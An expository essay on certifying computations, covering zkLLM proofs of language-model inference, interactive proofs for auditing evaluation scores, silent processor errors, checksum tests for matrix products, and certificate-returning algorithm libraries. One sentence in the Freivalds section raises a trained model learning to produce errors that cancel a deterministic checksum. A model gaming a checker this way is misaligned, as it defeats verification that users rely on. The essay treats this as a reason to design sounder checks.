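A neural network is also a program, so a company can prove that it ran a particular model on a customer's question. Much of the computation is matrix multiplication, which suits sum-check well. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system zkLLM could prove an inference by a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Newer systems may be faster, though many current models are larger.

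Such a proof shows that the company didn't substitute a cheaper model or alter the output, but not that the answer is correct. If a model wrongly answers 42 to an algebra question, the proof of inference is still valid, so it doesn't make the model self-proving for algebra. The proof also usually describes a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whose outputs may differ slightly from the original's.

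Interactive proofs can also support claims about a model's average accuracy. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) considers an auditor who wants to grade fewer answers than a full evaluation requires. In the simplest version, the company being audited grades a large random sample of answers and the auditor regrades a few of them. If the company has inflated the score by two percentage points, at least 2% of its grades must be wrong, and regrading 150 answers at random will find a wrong one about 95% of the time.

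### Whether the model should be the prover

The theory of self-proving models lets the verifier ask any number of questions, so in principle a model could learn to answer a sum-check verifier. But the model's arithmetic has to be exact. If the prover in the first example sends 3X + 1 instead of 3X, the verifier rejects a true claim. Amit and colleagues note that classical proof systems don't guarantee that an almost honest prover will convince the verifier. The computation also grows quickly with the number of variables. With 20 variables, each coefficient in the first message depends on more than 500,000 settings of the other 19.

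Ordinary software does the prover's arithmetic faster than a model and without mistakes, so the model should call it. The definition of a self-proving model still applies to the model and software together, because soundness doesn't depend on how the prover works. With a SNARK, though, soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power.

If the user has already chosen a program, a server can run it and prove that it ran correctly without a model. A model is useful if it writes the program and a formal proof that the program meets the user's specification, or if it finds a certificate that a checker confirms inside a zkVM. In both cases the model does the search, and the proving software only makes the result faster to check or keeps it secret.

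## How much practical computation can be certified

The share of practical computation that can be certified depends on whether one counts machine time, types of problem, or cases in which a wrong answer does serious harm. For example, generating an encryption key takes a fraction of a second, but an error in the key can make a whole archive unreadable. Checking keys would cover almost no machine time but could prevent some serious mistakes.

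### Machine time, problem types and costly errors

In *Profiling Hyperscale Big Data Processing*, Gonzalez, Kolli and colleagues (2023) measured how three Google data systems use processor time: the databases Spanner and BigTable and the query engine BigQuery. Together, these systems use more than 10% of the processor cycles in Google's fleet. On one day in 2022, 18% to 36% of each system's cycles went to core operations such as reading, filtering, joining and sorting. Another 32% to 40% went to "datacenter taxes", which include compression, cryptography, copying data and calls between machines. The remaining 32% to 42% went to operating systems, file systems, networking and shared libraries. An older profile of tens of thousands of machines, *Efficiency in warehouse-scale computers* (2017), put the datacenter tax at almost 30% of all cycles.

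Much of this work produces no answer to certify. Reserving memory and sending a packet are actions, and a program that does them wrongly usually fails in some way other than returning a wrong answer. Compression has an output that is easy to check, and Gonzalez and colleagues' figures imply that it takes about 4% to 12% of each system's cycles. Even if every core operation also had a checker, compression and the core operations together would make up less than half of the cycles.

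These figures are for ordinary processors. AI accelerators spend most of their arithmetic on matrix products, which can be checked quickly, so including them would raise the certifiable share considerably. But a neural network can multiply all its matrices correctly and still give a wrong answer.

Counting types of problem gives a higher share with certificates, which can reach 100% in a library of classical graph algorithms. However, the share depends on how one divides the problems. Planarity and matching could count as one type or two, and business software could count as one type or very many.

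Nobody seems to have measured what share of serious errors a certificate could have prevented. *SiliFuzz* (2021) argues that silent errors are often more dangerous than crashes, because most server software can tolerate crashes but not undetected corruption. A checker turns a silent error into a visible rejection, but it can't catch a mistake in the specification.

### The main workloads

| Workload | Exact specification? | Cheap check? | Case for a model as the prover |
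|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting and search | yes | yes | almost none |
| Database queries | yes, the query itself | for sorting, sums, merging and some others | choosing a fast way to run the query |
| Compression and storage | yes, if lossless | yes, decompress and compare | finding smaller encodings |
| Linear algebra | yes, with an error bound | for matrix products and many linear systems | little |
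| Scheduling and optimisation | yes, once someone writes down the constraints | for validity, and sometimes for optimality | strong |
| Compilation | yes, refinement | for part of a typical program | strong for short, heavily used code |
| Simulation | for the equations, but not for the real system | rarely | guessing solutions that a checker can bound |
| Training and running neural networks | for the arithmetic, but rarely for the answer | for matrix products and test scores | depends on the question the network answers |
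| Business logic | often only the program itself | rerunning, or partial checks | writing the program and its proof |

To check a sorted list, a program confirms that the output is in order and contains the same elements as the input. To compare the elements, it can pick a random number r, multiply together the values r − x for every element x in each list, modulo a large prime p, and check that the two products match. With r = 5 and p = 101, the input 3, 1, 2 gives 2·4·3 = 24. The false output 1, 2, 2 gives 4·3·3 = 36, so the checker rejects it. If two lists of n numbers below p have different elements, they pass with probability at most n/p.

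Hübschle-Schneider and Sanders (2018), in *Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations*, designed randomised checkers for sorting, merging, sums, averages, medians and several other operations on data spread over many machines. They report that checking sorts and sums added less than 5% to the running time. They left open whether the sum checker can be adapted to floating-point numbers, where rounding causes trouble.

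A model can do little to improve sorting, but it could help a database choose the order in which to join tables. A bad order makes the query slow without changing its result, much as a bad branching choice slows a SAT solver.

For lossless compression, the certificate is the compressed file. The checker decompresses it and compares the result with the original. Finding the smallest file can take a long search, so a model could look for better encodings while the decompressor stays the same. Ordinary storage checksums are a weaker check because they show only that data hasn't changed since the checksum was computed. If a faulty processor corrupted the data before then, the checksum will match the corrupted version.

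Scheduling is a better use for a model. Suppose two machines have to finish five jobs, which take 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours, as soon as possible. A common rule is to give the longest remaining job to the machine that is free first, which produces a 7-hour schedule. Putting the two 3-hour jobs on one machine and the rest on the other takes 6 hours. This is optimal, because two machines need at least 6 hours to do 12 hours of work. For larger problems, finding an optimal schedule can be very hard, but checking a schedule still takes one pass. This simple bound may then be too low to prove that a schedule is optimal, but it still limits how far the schedule can be from the optimum.

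Training a neural network is also a search, and some claims about its result are easy to check. Anyone with the network and the test questions can recompute its score with far less computation than training took. The score is an average, as with the algebra benchmarks, so confirming it does not certify individual answers.

In business software, the program is often the only exact statement of the rules. Accountants have long checked that total debits equal total credits, but this check is partial, because the books still balance if a refund goes to the wrong customer.

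### Why a computation goes uncertified

For some tasks, such as recommending a film or summarizing a contract, nobody can state exactly what a correct answer is. A checker could still confirm part of the answer, for example that every quotation in the summary appears in the contract.

Other tasks have an exact specification but no known short certificate. These include exact counts, the final state of a long simulation and the optimality of many tours and schedules. A new theorem can provide a short certificate for a particular problem, as Edmonds' did for matchings.

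Certificates would be pointless for a third group of computations, because rerunning the computation takes no more work than checking a certificate. Examples are adding up a column of whole numbers and calculating a payslip. A second run on another machine catches most hardware faults, but it repeats any bug in the software. Using an independently written program for the second run would also catch many of those bugs.

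Finally, a certificate may exist but require too much computation to produce, as is often true for exact counts and for zkVM proofs that a program ran correctly. Better tools can reduce the computation needed, but they cannot supply a missing specification.

A computation can have more than one of these problems. A weather forecast has no exact specification if the question is about tomorrow's weather. If the question is only what the forecasting program outputs, the specification is exact, but the obvious check is to run the program again.

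### Silent processor errors

Faulty processors provide the best evidence that checks that take little computation are already worth running. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reported that Facebook had found hundreds of processors that sometimes computed wrong results without signalling an error. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's data centres do this. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, with no clear improvement in newer ones.

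Among defective AI accelerators running training jobs, the median error rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. At this rate, a training run on 10,000 accelerators, 10 of them defective, would produce a wrong result every four or five days.

On one large platform, tests before deployment caught 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually found, later tests caught 29%, and monitoring of crashes and other suspicious events caught 49%. Checks built into critical software caught the last 10%, or 393 machines per million, which all the other methods had missed.

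Mitra and colleagues name matrix operations, signal processing, cryptography and compression as areas where checks add little overhead, whereas duplicating a block of a chip's logic and comparing the results more than doubles the block's area and energy use. Because the defects are permanent, occasional checks can also find a bad chip eventually. Google checked only 1% of the running time of thousands of training jobs. But a bad chip may corrupt some results before a check catches it, so occasional checks don't protect every answer as individual certificates would.

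The usual check on a matrix product C = AB is Freivalds' test with a vector of ones in place of a random vector. It adds up each row of C and compares the sums with A multiplied by the row sums of B. For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them gives 41 and 93. The rows of the correct product, (19, 22) and (43, 50), have the same sums. Similar checksums exist for several matrix factorisations and for Fourier transforms and sorting.

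If a fault changes 22 to 23, the first sum is 42 and the check fails. But the false row (20, 21) also adds up to 41 and passes. Accidental faults rarely cancel like this, but a trained model could learn to produce errors that do, so a self-proving model needs the random version.

Rounding also makes the two sums differ slightly even when the hardware works correctly, so the checker needs a threshold for the difference. The classical formula for that threshold doesn't hold in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in neural networks. The formula is valid only if the number of terms in each sum, multiplied by the relative rounding error, is at most 0.01. With 4,096 terms in bfloat16, that product is about 32.

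Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, instead measured the differences on 20,000 fault-free products and extrapolated a threshold that should cause a false alarm on about one product in a million. He then flipped single bits in finished products. The check caught 304 of 400 flips in the exponent, which sets a number's size. It caught none in 600 tests with flips in the lowest bits, which changed an entry by about 0.4% to 3%. His analysis code at first counted some infinite differences as passes, although these were the clearest failures.

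These were artificial faults on a single graphics processor, but real ones can be hard to catch too. Khosla cites an earlier study by Ma and colleagues in which checksums at higher precision missed the corruption on 14 of 15 faulty production machines. The errors were apparently small enough to look like rounding. Whole-number arithmetic involves no rounding, so any difference proves an error.

In other cases the best available check is a rerun. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SDCs in the Wild* that standard tests missed over 60% of the defective graphics processors in ByteDance's language-model training. The faults often appeared only with particular input data, so the researchers' tool replays the exact workload that failed. It has handled 40 incidents in production.

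### When a model is worth using as the prover

A model gains most where the answer is hard to find and easy to check. Suppose an existing program takes time T, while one attempt by the model and the check together take time t. If the checker accepts the attempt with probability p, and the user runs the program only after a rejection, the average time is

t + (1 − p)T,

which is less than T exactly when pT > t. If the program needs an hour and the model needs a minute, the model saves time as long as it succeeds more than once in 60 attempts. If the program sorts a list in a tenth of a second and the model takes ten seconds, p would have to exceed 100, which is impossible.

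The calculation assumes that the program takes equally long on every input. But a model may succeed mainly on easy inputs, which the program would also have solved quickly, and then it saves less time than calculated. Measuring the actual saving requires timing both on the same inputs.

A model is clearly the wrong tool for computing a greatest common divisor, because the extended Euclidean algorithm is faster and never fails. By contrast, a model is clearly useful for the Horn-clause problems that HornCraft solved after an established solver had failed on them. For a payroll system that applies the same rules every month, it makes more sense to use a model once, to write the program and a proof that the program follows the rules.

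A model can also be worth using even when it isn't faster. A better schedule may save a company more in fuel or wages than the extra computing costs, and the company can check the schedule before using it.

### Certifying code in widely used libraries

LEDA is the best-documented case of a library built around certificates. Abdulaziz and colleagues report that its developers began reimplementing all its algorithms this way around 1995. By 2010, no one had found an error in its graph algorithms for several years, despite heavy use by companies and universities. Certificates may explain only part of this record, since the developers also took unusual care in other ways.

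Newer libraries generally haven't followed LEDA's example. Abdulaziz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that Boost and LEMON were slightly faster than LEDA for some algorithms, but that neither was developed with the same attention to correctness. For example, all three libraries accept floating-point numbers as edge weights and capacities, but only LEDA ensured that rounding could not invalidate the results. Mehlhorn, a coauthor, co-founded LEDA, so the comparison is not independent.

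Individual functions do return certificates. Boost can produce an odd cycle for a graph that is not bipartite and a Kuratowski subgraph for one that is not planar, but only if the programmer asks for them. SciPy returns the multipliers along with the solution of a linear program. These multipliers are rounded, so a user who wants a guarantee still has to compute a safe bound from them.

There seems to be no survey of how many programs check the certificates that such functions offer. Checking is most established in SAT solving, where the main competition requires proofs. Graph libraries have had no comparable requirement, and their users mostly accept answers without checking them.
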